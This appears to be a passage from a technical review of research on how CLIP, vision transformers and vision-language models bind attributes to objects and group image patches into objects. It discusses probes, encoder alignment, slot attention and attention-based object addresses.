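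The best-known example of the failure is the purple lemon. Yamada and colleagues put photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side, such as a lemon and an aubergine, and had CLIP complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP chose the correct colour 1% of the time and the other object's colour 93% of the time. They argue that "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, while "purple" accounts for the aubergine, which the sentence would otherwise leave out. If so, the bias should disappear when the colours are unusual, since "lemon" doesn't account for a red lemon's colour. With unusual colours, CLIP chose the correct colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time, close to an even split.

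Koishigarina and colleagues argue that such tests are unfair to CLIP. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the label "yellow cube" includes a feature of each object, so a model trained on captions of whole scenes may find it a better match than a correct label for one object. They therefore describe both objects in each caption and swap only the colours to make the wrong one. CLIP still scores at or barely above chance.

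### Entangled neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, could cause a model to assign attributes to the wrong object. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", later layers might confuse a red circle with a green square. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for such neurons in CLIP using 500 pictures of one to five simple shapes. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features (shapes, colours and positions) appeared in them. One neuron in the sixteenth layer, for example, responded most to squares, circles and pink.

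For each pair of features, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues compared a superposition score with how often an image embedding lay closer to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with higher scores had more errors, but the researchers call the correlation weak and leave the question of a direct causal link to future work.

A bigger problem is that the score measures how strongly the neurons as a group prefer the two features, not whether the same neurons respond to both. It adds up, over the 1,000 most selective neurons, the share of each neuron's preferences that falls on either feature. Two neurons therefore add 2 to the score whether one responds only to red and the other only to square, or both respond half to red and half to square.

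Even a perfect disentanglement score wouldn't show that an embedding binds attributes to the right objects, because neurons that each encode a single concept can still fail to do this. An embedding with one unit each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" has no entanglement, but it is a bag of concepts that doesn't record which color belongs to which shape. Neurons that mix concepts don't necessarily lose information if later layers can separate the concepts along other directions. Entanglement may add noise to CLIP's embeddings, but it doesn't explain why the model's errors take the form of swapped attributes.

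### Two encoders that don't line up

Koishigarina and colleagues tested the image and text embeddings separately. For each object, such as the cube, they trained a linear probe to read its colour from the embedding of a two-object scene. They also trained a single matrix *A* and scored captions by the dot product of the image embedding with *A* times the text embedding, leaving both encoders unchanged. The table gives the share of correct answers:

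| Test | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between captions, CLIP | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Attribute of a given object, image probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Attribute of a given object, text probe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choosing between captions, with matrix *A* | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Chance is 0.50 for the captions and 0.12 to 0.25 for the probes. Both embeddings encode which attribute belongs to which object, and a matrix with about 590,000 entries is enough to align them on this pairing. Before this correction, the image and text probes used quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.20 between their weights. Afterward, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.78. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encoders contain the information and that only the alignment between them is faulty.

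According to the paper's appendix, the researchers tested the probes on combinations of two coloured objects that were held out of the training data. For example, the training data might include brown cubes beside blue spheres but no brown cube beside a red cylinder. The main text describes each pairing of attribute and object as unique to one part of the data, which could be misread to mean that brown cubes themselves were held out. A probe for the cube's colour trained without brown cubes would have had no example of the answer "brown". Because each coloured object did appear in training, a probe could pass by memorizing what each one contributes to an embedding.

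A control experiment tested whether the probes would also succeed on a bag of concepts. The researchers trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects, then fitted the same probes. Accuracy on CLEVR was 66% for images and 85% for text. Guessing which of the two colours belongs to the cube would give about 56%, since the two objects sometimes share a colour. The image result is reasonably close to 56%, but the text result is far above it, so training a network only to list colours doesn't remove the information about which object has which colour. Even an untrained encoder's embeddings contain some of this information.

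As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to ten, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of the text probes stayed above 80%. Koishigarina and colleagues also used a search task like Treisman and Gelade's, with a red sphere hidden among green spheres and red cubes. A list of the concepts present is little help in detecting the red sphere, because the other objects already include red things and spheres. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, whereas matching the images to captions did no better than chance.

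The matrix helped less on photographs. It raised accuracy on ARO's attributes from 63% to 69% and on relations from 63% to 82%, reaching about the same accuracy as NegCLIP. When trained without hard negatives, it reached only 64% on attributes and 59% on relations, so it may partly have learned which captions sound wrong. The matrix also lowered CLIP's accuracy in naming ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

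### Object vectors without a rule

In their study of concept binding, Uselis and colleagues next asked how CLIP stores the pairing of attributes with objects. They estimated a vector for each kind of object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, then approximated the embedding of each two-object scene by adding the vectors of its objects. On PUG:SPARE, these sums explained 75% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, or 84% with separate vectors for objects on the left and right. Sums of concept vectors explained 30% and 71%, respectively. For text embeddings, the best figures were 92% with object vectors and 84% with concept vectors. A sum of concept vectors therefore accounts for most of an embedding, but object vectors capture some information that it misses.

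If a scene is a sum of objects, replacing one of them should be simple arithmetic:

new embedding = e(scene) − u(red cube) + u(green cube).

On CLEVR scenes whose two objects had neither colour nor shape in common, the edited embedding was closest to a picture of the intended scene in 100% of cases. When the objects shared one of these, such as a red cube and a red sphere, the success rate fell to 38%. For a larger CLIP model, it fell from 98% to 10%. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' contributions overlap, so subtracting the red cube also removes some of the sphere's red. The sum therefore describes scenes well only when the concepts don't repeat.

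The structure also appears, more weakly, in less artificial pictures. In 625 generated product photographs of things like striped mugs and floral chairs, a sum of two object vectors was closest to the right scene 54% of the time, compared with 0.16% by chance.

To test which part of the embedding the probes use, Uselis and colleagues removed the concept vectors from each PUG:SPARE embedding and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for recognizing concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for recognizing whole objects. Removing the object vectors instead lowered both accuracies to 2% or less, while removing vectors of the wrong objects had little effect. These results locate the pairing in the remainders *r*.

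The test is less informative about what CLIP has learned. Linear probes rely on differences between averages, so removing each object's average almost guarantees that they fail. An untrained encoder shows the same pattern. Removing concepts lowered its object recognition from 71% to 66%, and removing objects lowered it to zero.

The most important experiment tests whether the remainders follow a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from only the labels of its two objects, such as "red, cube, blue, sphere". They then tested it on scenes made entirely of coloured shapes left out of training. They applied probes fitted to real embeddings to the predictions, and counted a prediction as correct if the probes ranked every object in the scene above every absent one.

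Predictions from CLIP's image embeddings contained the right concepts 97% of the time and the right objects 17% of the time. A predictor that got both colours and both shapes right but ranked the four possible pairings at random would get the objects right one time in six, so CLIP's 17% is what guessing the pairings would give. Across all the network sizes and amounts of training data tested, object recognition for image embeddings never exceeded 20%. DINOv2 reached 10% and CLIP's text encoder 21%. Two other kinds of predictor, based on decision trees, did no better.

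So CLIP seems to have something like a separate remainder for each combination, with no rule that would predict the remainder for a missing one. However, CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and PUG:SPARE has 96 combinations of colour and animal, which may be too few to learn even a regular rule from.

### Models that do learn a rule

Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch to test whether they can learn a general rule for binding. Each scene was a list of up to two objects, written as symbols, and the test scenes contained only objects not seen in training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training to bind well, and with 2,500 or more they needed about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

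These models had two advantages that CLIP lacks. Special symbols marked where each object began and ended, so the input already grouped the attributes correctly. The training also used wrong answers with swapped attributes, which a bag-of-concepts representation can't distinguish from the right ones. A second version, trained on the pixels of coloured squares with coloured borders, lacked the first advantage but kept the second. It also generalized, even when the squares overlapped. The experiments show that a single embedding can support binding of new objects, but not that CLIP would have learned to do this from more captions of the usual kind.

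Small networks could predict the embeddings of these models on unseen objects, which they couldn't do for CLIP. To identify the rule, Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas with learned vectors. The first adds the concepts. The second also multiplies colour and shape within each object, as in the table of invented vectors above. The third, which fitted best, adds a product across the whole scene:

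v₁(colour of object 1) × v₁(shape of object 1) × v₂(colour of object 2) × v₂(shape of object 2).

The subscripts give "red" a separate vector for each place, so swapping the colours changes the result. If "red" had the same vector in both places, this product would lose the pairing just as a sum does, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Across about 500 models, this formula best predicted the embeddings of the models that were best at recognizing new objects. When applied to CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts, but object recognition was near zero. This is good evidence that models that generalize combine concepts approximately by multiplication, but weaker evidence for this exact formula, since the researchers tried only three formulas.

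### Matching parts instead of wholes

The explanations so far take CLIP's way of scoring for granted. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, argue that the fault lies in reducing the match between picture and caption to one cosine similarity. They cut each picture into overlapping crops and split the caption into phrases, so "a black cat and a white dog" becomes "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. CLIP embeds every crop and phrase separately. The score for the picture is

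(1/M) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cropᵢ, phraseⱼ),

the average over the *M* phrases of each one's similarity to its best crop.

They tested this on CLEVR scenes in which two pictures and two captions differ only by a swap. The table gives the percentage of sets that pass the same group test as in *Winoground*, for CLIP and for the largest SigLIP 2 model:

| Model and scoring | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity | Average |
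|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole picture | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| CLIP, crops | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| SigLIP 2, whole picture | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| SigLIP 2, crops | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 56.4 |

The gain for colour is very large and required no training, but cropping removes the need for the encoder to bind attributes to objects. If a crop contains only the red cube, "red" can't belong to any other object, so even an encoder that produced a pure bag of concepts would succeed. The experiment shows that CLIP recognizes attributes well one object at a time, as Lewis's single-object test had already shown, but it doesn't show what the embedding of the whole picture contains. The small gains for size and quantity are consistent with this, since enlarging a crop to the encoder's input size removes most of the information about how big the object was,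 and counting requires all the objects at once. The method is also slow because, as *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) notes, each image-text pair needs several passes through the model.

In a follow-up experiment without crops, Miranda and colleagues ran each frozen encoder once and trained a small transformer to compare all the patch tokens with all the word tokens. For Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder, training this transformer on COCO captions raised the average on the swapped CLEVR scenes from 8.5% to 30.0%. The same transformer scored 1.9% when given only the two whole embeddings, and fine-tuning the entire model gave 8.3%. For CLIP, comparing patch and word tokens raised the average from 1.4% to 15.1%. This is below the 17% that random scores would give, so the CLIP result by itself doesn't demonstrate binding.

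Other models also do better when image and text can interact before the final score. BLIP has one output that compares two embeddings, as CLIP does, and another that processes image and text together. Yamada and colleagues report that the first output passes 8% of the *Winoground* sets and the second passes 21%.

However, interaction can also lead a model to learn an object's usual colour, such as yellow for lemons, rather than to identify its colour in the picture. Adding a transformer to frozen CLIP and training it to answer questions about photographs raised accuracy at naming the colour of normally coloured fruit from 1% to 35%. On unusually coloured fruit, accuracy fell from 44% to 22%, and the model mostly named colours that weren't in the picture.

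### How misalignment and irregularity can both hold

Koishigarina's results suggest that a simple linear correction is enough to match attributes to the right objects, while Uselis's suggest that CLIP has no general rule such a correction could use. The apparent conflict can be explained by which objects the correction was trained on.

If a scene's embedding is a sum of object vectors, every scene with a brown cube includes the same vector u(brown cube). A probe or matrix that has learned to process this vector in scenes with a blue sphere can also process it in scenes with a red cylinder. This only requires the remainder r(brown, cube) to stay the same across scenes, not to resemble the remainder for a brown sphere or a green cube.

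If brown cubes never appeared in training, however, the matrix has to map the text encoder's remainder for "brown cube" to the image encoder's using only what was learned from other objects. This might work if the two encoders share a rule, such as a product of the same concepts, but it can't work if the remainders are just two tables of unrelated numbers.

Koishigarina and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison in their appendix. They trained the matrix on the two-object scenes of Lewis and colleagues, where some pairs of colour and shape are missing from the training data, and it scored 1.29%. When they reshuffled the same data so that every pair appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. The encoders are misaligned, and a matrix can correct this for each object it has learned about. Learning each one is practical for 24 coloured shapes but not for every combination of attribute and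 object that a photograph might contain.

Irregularity may also help explain why the misalignment arose. Uselis and colleagues argue that two encoders are more likely to agree on new objects if both follow a simple rule, because fewer simple rules than complex ones fit the same data. They consider this a likely cause but haven't shown that it is. Two irregular encoders could also agree on familiar objects if training rewarded that agreement, but ordinary CLIP training rarely does.

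### What would separate the explanations

If entangled neurons cause models to assign attributes to the wrong objects, an encoder with less entangled features should make fewer of these errors. A test could compare Sparse CLIP, whose embeddings activate only a small share of their features, with an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, using captions that differ only in which object has which attribute.

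Distinguishing misalignment from irregularity would require far more pairs than the 24 in Lewis's scenes, only 14 of which were in the training set. The score of 1.29% could just mean that 14 pairs are too few. If each encoder follows a regular rule and the two rules are only misaligned, the matrix should begin to work on new pairs when trained on thousands. If the remainders are irregular, accuracy on new pairs should stay low however many training pairs there are.

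A test of the scoring explanation should give the encoder the whole picture only once, then compare a readout of the patch tokens with a readout of the final embedding. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trains an attention readout on the final patch tokens of a frozen encoder to test whether the pairing of attributes with objects is missing from the encoder or is lost when the tokens are combined into a single vector. The recovery reported in its title suggests that the pairing is lost when the tokens are combined, which also fits the evidence that patch tokens encode which patches belong together.

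Tests of the final embedding should include nonlinear readouts. Huang and colleagues point out that analyses of CLIP as a bag of words rely mainly on linear probes, which could miss an attribute-object pairing stored in a more complicated form. Miranda and colleagues' transformer, trained on whole embeddings, was nonlinear and still failed on the swapped scenes. Their patch version did far better for Perception Encoder, with the same training data and the same change from photographs to rendered shapes. At least for that model, the pairing seems much easier to find before the patches become one vector.

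## Grouping image patches into objects

A vision transformer's patch tokens contain far more information about which attributes go together than does its class token, which summarises the whole image. In scenes with 18 coloured shapes, Huang and colleagues recovered 92.2% of the information about which coloured shapes were present from DINOv2's patch tokens, and 48.5% from its class token. Small shapes are an easy case, because one patch may contain both an object's colour and much of its outline. A zebra in a photograph can cover dozens of patches, some showing only stripes and others only a hoof, and a second zebra may stand right beside it. Counting the zebras, or telling which one is lying down, requires information about which patches belong to the same animal. Each patch token starts with only its own pixels and position, so this information has to come from comparing tokens, which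 happens only in attention.

### Doubts about transformers, and slots as the alternative

Cognitive scientists have doubted that vision transformers can group image patches into objects, and Li and colleagues list their reasons. The architecture has no dedicated mechanism for flexible grouping. It also has no recurrence, so it can't refine a first guess about the objects by passing it back through the same layers. Some also consider such networks incapable of handling symbols like "zebra 1" and "zebra 2". Earlier experiments had found that self-attention tends to group patches with similar low-level features rather than patches from the same object. Li and colleagues reply that training could still produce a signal for which patches belong together if that signal improves the network's predictions.

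*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) builds the grouping into the network. The method starts with a few random vectors, called slots. In each round, it divides a total weight of 1 among the slots at every image location, based on the dot product between each slot and that location. If one slot gets 0.9 of a location's weight, the others share the remaining 0.1. The method then uses these weights to average the locations for each slot, and a small recurrent network updates the slot with the result. After three rounds, each slot ideally represents one object. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to a learned version of soft k-means clustering.

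Trained only to reconstruct the picture from its slots, the method separated the objects in simple CLEVR scenes almost perfectly. Its adjusted Rand index was 98.8, where 100 is a perfect match with the true objects and 0 is the average for random groupings. A network with an ordinary MLP in place of slot attention reached 60.4.

### The IsSameObject probe

Li and colleagues tested whether ordinary transformers learn to group patches without slots. They trained probes to decide whether two patch activations, *x* and *y*, come from the same object, a property they call *IsSameObject*. The probes differ in how they combine the two activations:

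- The linear probe computes σ(w · x + w · y + b).
- The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each unit of *x* by the same unit of *y* and computes σ(w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + b).
- The full quadratic probe computes σ(xᵀWy + b), which also includes products of different units.
- The pointwise probes classify each patch separately, by object class or by individual object, and then take the dot product of the two lists of probabilities.

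A linear probe can't tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose w · x is 3 for every patch on the left zebra and 1 for every patch on the right one. Two left patches then add up to 6, two right patches to 2, and a mixed pair to 4. The mixed pair's sum is always halfway between the sums of the two matching pairs, so no threshold can separate it from both. Multiplying the values works if we first subtract 2 from each. The patches then have values of 1 and −1, and the product is 1 for both matching pairs and −1 for the mixed pair.

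The pointwise class probe has a different weakness, which is that it compares patches by class and can't tell whether they belong to the same object. If the probe gives one patch a 90% probability of zebra and 10% of horse, and another 80% and 20%, the pair's score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, whether or not the patches show the same zebra.

On ADE20K photographs, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate of these from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the signal is spread over combinations of units. It also beat both pointwise probes, and Li and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more than the class of each patch. Simpler readouts, such as cosine similarity or the next layer's own query-key product, were also less accurate.

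The probe's best accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". A single threshold on the distance between two patches gives 77.2%, about a quarter of the way from that baseline to the probe's accuracy. The paper doesn't make clear whether this distance is measured in the picture or in activation space.

### How much the training objective matters

Li and colleagues found the strongest grouping signal in DINOv2 and the weakest in MAE, and concluded that networks learn to group patches under particular training objectives. They suggest that DINO's training rewards features that stay the same across different crops of an object, while class labels and captions give objects something like a name.

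Two later studies produced different rankings. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, put two dots on each of 255 photographs and asked 72 students whether both dots were on the same object. They matched the distances, so dots on one object were about as far apart as dots on two. The students were right 90% of the time. For each vision model, a small network then had to give the same answer from the activations of the two patches under the dots. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs, which appearance alone can't tell apart. The table gives accuracy in percent:

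| Training | Li and colleagues, photographs | Adeli and colleagues, two dots | Tartaglini and Lepori, identical blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 98.7 |
| Class labels | 84.2 | 70.6–72.2 | 95.5 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | not tested | 91.3 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 | 99.0 |
| Baseline | 72.6 | 50 | 50.1 |

MAE comes last in the first test, ahead of the supervised models in the second, and first in the third. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of layer. Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, whereas Li's supervised model performed best 39% of the way through its layers. Li's comparison also favours DINOv2, which processed each picture whole, whereas CLIP processed an enlarged picture in several crops, so patches in different crops never exchanged information. The blobs have a uniform colour, so grouping their patches doesn't require connecting parts that look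 different, such as a striped flank and a hoof. MAE can evidently represent which patches belong together in a simple scene, but it is less clear how well it does so in photographs.

Adeli and colleagues also fine-tuned four supervised models to keep classifying ImageNet images while matching DINOv3's similarity for every pair of patches in an image. Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because each model is compared with itself before fine-tuning.

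Tartaglini and Lepori tested one possible cue for the grouping, the continuity of an outline from one patch to the next. When they rotated or shuffled the patches of the blobs, which breaks the outline, the best probe accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points but stayed above 80%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar, since they had trained the probes only on intact blobs. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when it continues a curve. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with their average outputs often lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori call these results positive but somewhat preliminary.

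### From individual objects to classes

To see where in the network the grouping arises, Li and colleagues applied their probe to a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches with similar surfaces. Middle layers separated the individual cars. Later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together, and by the last layer, many pairs of patches taken one from each identical car scored near 1.

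Yet accuracy on ADE20K was highest at layer 18 of 24, well after the representations of the identical cars had begun to merge. This is probably because most pairs of objects in those photographs differ in class, so a probe can become more accurate overall while getting worse at separating identical objects. The peak accuracy of 90.2% therefore comes from a layer that already groups patches partly by class.

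Li and colleagues prove that only position can distinguish two identical patches in their interactions with other tokens. They also find that a patch's coordinates become harder to decode around layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and discards it once it is no longer needed.

Li and colleagues then examined the form of the signal using four copies of one car, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted the activations of patches on the first car from those of the corresponding patches on the other three, which should cancel what the patches have in common. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, along three principal components, so a few dimensions are evidently enough to distinguish the copies. But the copies differ only in where they are, so the clusters could encode location without any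 grouping into objects. Li and colleagues count any difference due to position as part of the binding signal, so their analysis can't show whether the clusters reflect grouping or only location.

### Whether the network uses the grouping

If the signal guides attention, patches should attend more to patches that score high with them on *IsSameObject*. In a scene with two identical cars, the correlations between the score at one layer and attention at the next were 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers. The higher value corresponds to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues expected a modest correlation because attention has many other functions.

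They also intervened at layer 18, shuffling only the part of each activation that the probe relies on among the patches of the picture. They then retrained linear classifiers to label the patches. Mean IoU fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for labelling by class and from 35.1% to 28.2% for separating individual objects. The shuffling also made the model worse at the task it had learned, raising DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

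The opposite intervention replaced this part of each activation with its average over the patch's true object. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0% but slightly lowered the score for classes, to 43.6%. An equal mix of the average and the original raised both scores above baseline, to 36.4% and 44.9%. These gains are small given that the intervention uses the correct object outlines.

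The shuffling results don't show whether disrupting an equally large but unrelated part of the activations would hurt performance as much. The segmentation scores come from classifiers that the researchers trained on top of the model, so only the training loss is evidence about the model's own computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between object binding and downstream performance, and that dividing an activation cleanly into features and binding is a simplification.

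### A signal that fades with distance

Two patches drawn at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. The table gives the average probability of "same" for pairs that really are on the same object, at layer 6 of DINOv3-Large. All sizes and distances are in patches:

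| Distance | Object size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The probability falls down each column but hardly changes along the rows, at least at short distances. So when accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more, the main reason is that large objects contain more distant pairs. Singal describes the decline with the formula

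P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where *d* is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and *c* is a floor that it approaches. On COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. Of the part above the floor, 37% is left at a distance of 5.5 patches and 14% at 11. CLIP showed the same pattern, while in MAE the probe was barely better than chance.

The decline from near to far pairs appeared with three kinds of probe, and Singal concludes that it is a property of the representation. But all three were trained on the same labelled pairs, in which patches that are close together are more likely to belong to the same object. When a probe can't identify the object from the activations, using position improves its predictions on these pairs, so the training pairs may cause some of the decline. The size of the decline also depended on the probe, ranging from 0.19 to 0.44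 in DINOv3.

A decline with distance doesn't rule out real grouping either. The students Adeli and colleagues tested also took longer to respond when two dots on the same object were farther apart, and this isn't taken to mean that people don't see whole objects.

Singal finds the decline largely unsurprising, since neighbouring patches have similar features, and puts more weight on the floor. Proximity can't explain why distant patches of one object would still be linked. However, a floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without the probability the probe gives to pairs on different objects at the same distance. If that were also 0.43, the floor would contain no information about objects.

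### Two objects of the same class

The probe correctly labeled two objects "different" less often when they belonged to the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Objects of one class, such as animals in a herd, are often close together, so proximity alone could produce such a gap. Singal controls for this by comparing same-class and different-class pairs within distance bands and averaging the results across bands.

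For example, suppose the probe correctly classifies 70% of nearby same-class pairs and 80% of nearby different-class pairs, and 85% of distant same-class pairs and 95% of distant different-class pairs. The gap is 10 points at either distance. But if 80% of the same-class pairs are nearby and only 20% of the different-class pairs are, the overall accuracies are 73% and 92%, a gap of 19 points. Comparing pairs within each distance band gives the true gap of 10 points.

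In Singal's data, the gap was still 12.6 points after matching for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. Matching doesn't preserve every gap, however. Partly hidden objects had seemed to be grouped 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but this difference practically disappeared after matching for size.

Another possible explanation is that objects of the same class, such as two zebras, have similar features. Singal tested this with a classifier that labels two patches "same" whenever their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Its gap was 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, at most about half the trained probe's gap. He infers that the binding signal itself groups partly by class. The probe's training could also explain the result. If most of its "different" examples came from different classes, training would have favored relying on class, even if the activations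 also contained a signal for individuals. Training a probe only on pairs from the same class would show which explanation is right.

Singal also links the floor to class, because the two rise and fall roughly together through the network. This is the weakest part of his argument, since he measured only four layers in each of two models, and in DINOv2 the floor and the class gap peak at different layers.

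The distance and class results show that an accuracy of 90.2% overstates how much a model's activations encode about individual objects, because a probe can reach high accuracy partly by using proximity and class. Both cues are misleading for neighbouring patches on different objects of the same class, where grouping matters most for counting objects or describing one among several.

### Individuals without the help of distance or class

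*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tests this case. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs split between two objects of the same category in the same picture. For every offset, such as three patches right and one down, it uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so neither distance nor direction distinguishes them. The score is the AUC, the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair. Without the matching, proximity alone reaches an AUC of 0.79 on COCO.

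In eight pretrained transformers, the cosine similarity of patch activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 on the matched pairs, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing queries, keys or attention weights inside selected attention heads raised the score to between 0.62 and 0.81. The same heads' values, which determine what information a token receives, preserved the category better. So the heads separate two zebras mainly by where their patches attend. The researchers used labelled pictures to choose the heads but didn't train a probe, so the result doesn't depend on what a probe might have learned, but it also doesn't show how well Li's quadratic probe would do on these pairs. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that queries, keys and values all contain information about objects, across all layers, so other heads may contain it too.

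The ranking of training objectives changes again on this test. On COCO, MAE and DINOv3 tied for the best score, 0.765, while the original DINO and the supervised model scored lowest, at about 0.62.

*Objects as Addresses* defines a patch's *attention address* as the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If 75% of a patch's attention goes to row 2 and 25% to row 6, its address is row 3. In one DINOv2 head, patches on different body parts of the same person had similar addresses despite looking different, and the distance between addresses separated people with an AUC of 0.935.

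Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in layer 10 of 12 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 1.0. Li's probe, by contrast, could no longer distinguish identical cars in the late layers of a larger DINOv2. Information about individual objects can evidently persist in attention after it has become hard to read from the activations.

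A patch's query alone partly determines where it attends. The average key at each position in the picture follows a simple curve in its row and column, and the query's dot product with this pattern determines which region receives more attention. Clustering patches by this component of their queries separated objects of the same category in COCO photographs with an adjusted Rand index of 61.5. Clustering DINOv2's final activations scored 28.9, clustering patch coordinates alone scored 32.5, and SPOT, a model trained with slots, scored 35.6. The background remained fragmented and the outlines of objects were imperfect, so the method is still far from dividing the scene completely into objects.

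An intervention shows that this component controls where the head attends. In 215 scenes, the researchers took a patch on person A and replaced this part of its query with the same part from a patch on person B. Before the change, the patch's attention to A exceeded its attention to B by 50 percentage points. Afterwards, its attention to B was higher by 22 points. Equally large changes to the rest of the query left attention to A higher by 49 points. Two later heads that also separate individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A. The edit therefore redirects one head without changing which person the rest of the network associates with the patch.

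## How a vision-language model finds an object and reads off its attributes

Suppose a VLM receives a picture of a red square beside a blue circle, followed by the words "the colour of the square is". To continue with "red", the language model first has to find the image tokens that cover the square. In at least one model, some attention heads compute the square's location, and later heads use it to fetch the colour. The experiments that found these mechanisms used small open models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters.

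### What the image tokens carry

Because the vision encoder mixes information between patches, the presence of a square could be encoded in almost any of the image tokens, such as the few with unusually long vectors that seem to describe the whole image. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected image tokens with an average token and checking whether the model could still identify an object. They used COCO photographs with a small target object, and kept only those where the model failed to identify the target once noise covered it, to rule out guesses from the surroundings.

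The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The model had to describe the picture, say whether it contained the object, or answer an open question such as what is on the bed:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
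| Tokens with long vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Replacing a similar number of random tokens did less damage, so most of the information lies in and around the object. The model still answered about 85% of the yes-or-no questions correctly without the object's own tokens, presumably by using the neighbouring ones.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports the same pattern in the newer InternVL3.5-8B. When asked to list the objects in a photograph, the model named the target 83.3% of the time. Replacing the target's tokens lowered this to 33.2%, while replacing a random 48% of all image tokens lowered it only to 81.7%. With only the object's inner tokens replaced, the model still named it 81.9% of the time. Many of an object's tokens evidently carry enough information to identify it.

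Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the image tokens before the language model processed them. Shuffling the tokens within the object made no difference to naming it, and shuffling the whole image lowered the naming rate by only two points. The encoder has therefore already recognized the object from its parts. Shuffling the tokens within the object did reduce InternVL3.5's success rate at drawing a box around it, from 72.6% to 37.7%, though LLaVA's hardly changed. They conclude that the tokens mark out an object's extent largely regardless of their arrangement, which fits the results for LLaVA better than those for InternVL3.5.

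### Questions that change the image tokens

In the language model of these VLMs, each token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so a question can change the representations of the image tokens only if it comes before the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) looked for such changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

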